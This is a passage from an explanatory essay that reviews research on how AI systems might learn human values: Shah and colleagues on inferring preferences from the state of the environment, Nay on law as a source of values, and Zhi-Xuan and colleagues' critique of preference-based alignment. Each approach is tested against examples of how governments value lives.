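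In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. A robot that only follows her literal instruction takes that path and breaks the vase. Their algorithm instead considers various reward functions Alice might have, simulates how she would have moved around the room under each one, and calculates how likely those movements would be to leave the room as the robot finds it.

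For example, suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and someone who didn't care about vases would have a 50% chance of breaking this one on each trip. If Alice doesn't care, the chance that the vase is still intact is 1 in 32. If she does, it is almost certain to be intact. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact should be about 97% confident that she cares. It learns nothing about whether she minds people walking on the carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way. The robot then adds the inferred reward function to the instruction and walks around the vase.

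Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms. The robot could also learn tasks. When it found apples in a basket near some trees, it inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. But when a vase stood in a part of the room that Alice had no reason to cross, the robot broke it, because the vase would probably have stayed intact whether or not Alice cared about it. The robot avoided this mistake when it was uncertain where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken the vase.

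The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is better evidence of care, but it does worse at learning what to pursue. Collecting only two apples in a hundred steps suggests that Alice hardly wants apples, since she could have collected many more.

The apple inference would go badly wrong if applied to a society. A machine that treated the whole United States of 1992 as one Alice would infer from the missing sickle cell tests that she put almost no value on those children's lives, yet it would also find her paying for very expensive controls on benzene waste. Shah and colleagues suggest that future algorithms might model an environment as the work of several people with different goals. For a government, such a model would also need to include who had the power and the money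 to act.

Overturned rules cause similar errors. A machine that examined American law after the court struck down the asbestos ban would find asbestos brake linings permitted, and would need a record of the lawsuit to infer why. A change of government can also change what the machine observes, so features that have survived several governments should be better evidence of a society's values than recent ones. Even these can mislead, because a dangerous road bend that nobody has straightened for fifty years may look like something people wanted to keep.

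Some values leave no trace of this kind. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer this preference. Their method also assumes that the robot already knows how its environment works and which features might matter. These assumptions are much harder to meet for a country than for a simulated room. The method seems much more useful as a reason for a machine to be careful with what it finds than as a way to decide how many lives a health service should save.

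### Law as a source of values

Nay (2022) argues in *Law Informs Code* that lawmaking and legal interpretation turn vague human goals into instructions others can follow, and that AI systems should learn from both. Both sources come with explanations. Legislators can't foresee every case, so they often write broad standards, such as a duty of reasonable care, and courts work out how these apply to new cases. AI developers similarly can't specify in advance what a system should do in every situation.

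In Nay's proposal, contracts and standards would help a system understand what its user wants. For example, a financial adviser owes a client duties of care and loyalty, and a system could learn from the many recorded cases in which advisers met or breached those duties. From public law, the system would learn what the rest of society does not want it to do, even if its user asks.

He prefers law to surveys, to people labelling examples as ethical or unethical, and to developers' own beliefs, because none of these has an authoritative way to combine different people's views. Legislatures and courts do, and a court's opinion can settle a disputed question. He accepts that law partly reflects who has held political power and doesn't perfectly summarise what citizens want, but he considers it the most legitimate source available.

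The evidence on unequal costs is a problem for this proposal if a system is supposed to extract one set of values from the law. American statutes differ on whether an agency may weigh costs at all, so a system that averaged them would arrive at a value of life that no legislature had approved. Nay could reply that the system shouldn't average them, because it could apply each statute to the cases it covers, as a competent lawyer would. That is a good answer for those cases but gives little guidance where no statute applies.

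His proposal handles overturned rules better than the alternatives do. An algorithm given only the EPA's bans would infer a value of $49 million, but one that was also given the court's opinion would learn that the asbestos ban was no longer in force, and why. Legal records often contain this kind of explanation, which the asbestos record lacks.

Changes of government are harder to handle. Nay wants systems to keep up with the law as it changes. Such a system would have adjusted when, in January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on deaths from fine particles. That might be correct for a system that helps the agency comply with its own procedures, but it would be a mistake for one that is trying to learn how much Americans care about early deaths from air pollution, because public opinion did not change that day.

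This suggests that law is better evidence of what an AI system is allowed to do than of what people value. Law also leaves out some of the people a system affects. Nay takes up a question from earlier work about whose views to include when combining many people's values. A country's law gives most weight to the people it governs, and the record on foreign aid shows how little weight outsiders can receive. Nay adds that people must remain in charge of lawmaking and that AI must not corrupt it. If AI systems helped write the laws they later learned from, the law would become weaker evidence of what people want.

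### The case against using preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward function is the wrong thing to look for. They criticise four assumptions behind most work on aligning AI with human values: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy some combination of their preferences.

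Part of their argument is that a preference only ranks one option above another, without recording the reasons. Those reasons usually involve richer ideas such as honesty, health or fairness, and without them it is hard to predict what someone would want in a new situation. An analyst who knows only that the EPA preferred banning roof coatings to allowing them cannot tell whether the next decision will depend on cancer, blame or the wording of a statute.

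Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people can't always put their values on one scale. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. A single reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model such decisions in stages. People first judge the options by each value separately, then try to weigh those judgments against each other, which sometimes fails, and only then choose.

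This could explain why some survey respondents kept choosing an environmental programme even when the alternative would save 100 times as many lives. To fit their choices, a reward function would have to include an enormous preference for preventing one kind of death. They may instead have refused to put clean air and lives on the same scale, or not paid attention to the numbers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. Different systems could then follow different standards, and nobody would need to combine all of humanity's preferences into one function. The researchers present this as a research programme and do not claim a decisive argument for any single part of it.

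Their proposal fits the evidence in some ways. NICE's published threshold, with its stated exceptions for dying patients and rare diseases, is a standard for one role, and it is much easier to follow than a value inferred from NICE's past decisions. But setting such a standard still requires trading money against health. Somebody had to choose £20,000 rather than £50,000 per year of good health, and in 2026 a trade deal helped to change the figure. People negotiating such a standard for an AI system would need to know how much health their choice would buy, what it would displace and what the public would be willing to pay. To find out what the public would pay, they would have to go back to wages, past decisions and surveys.
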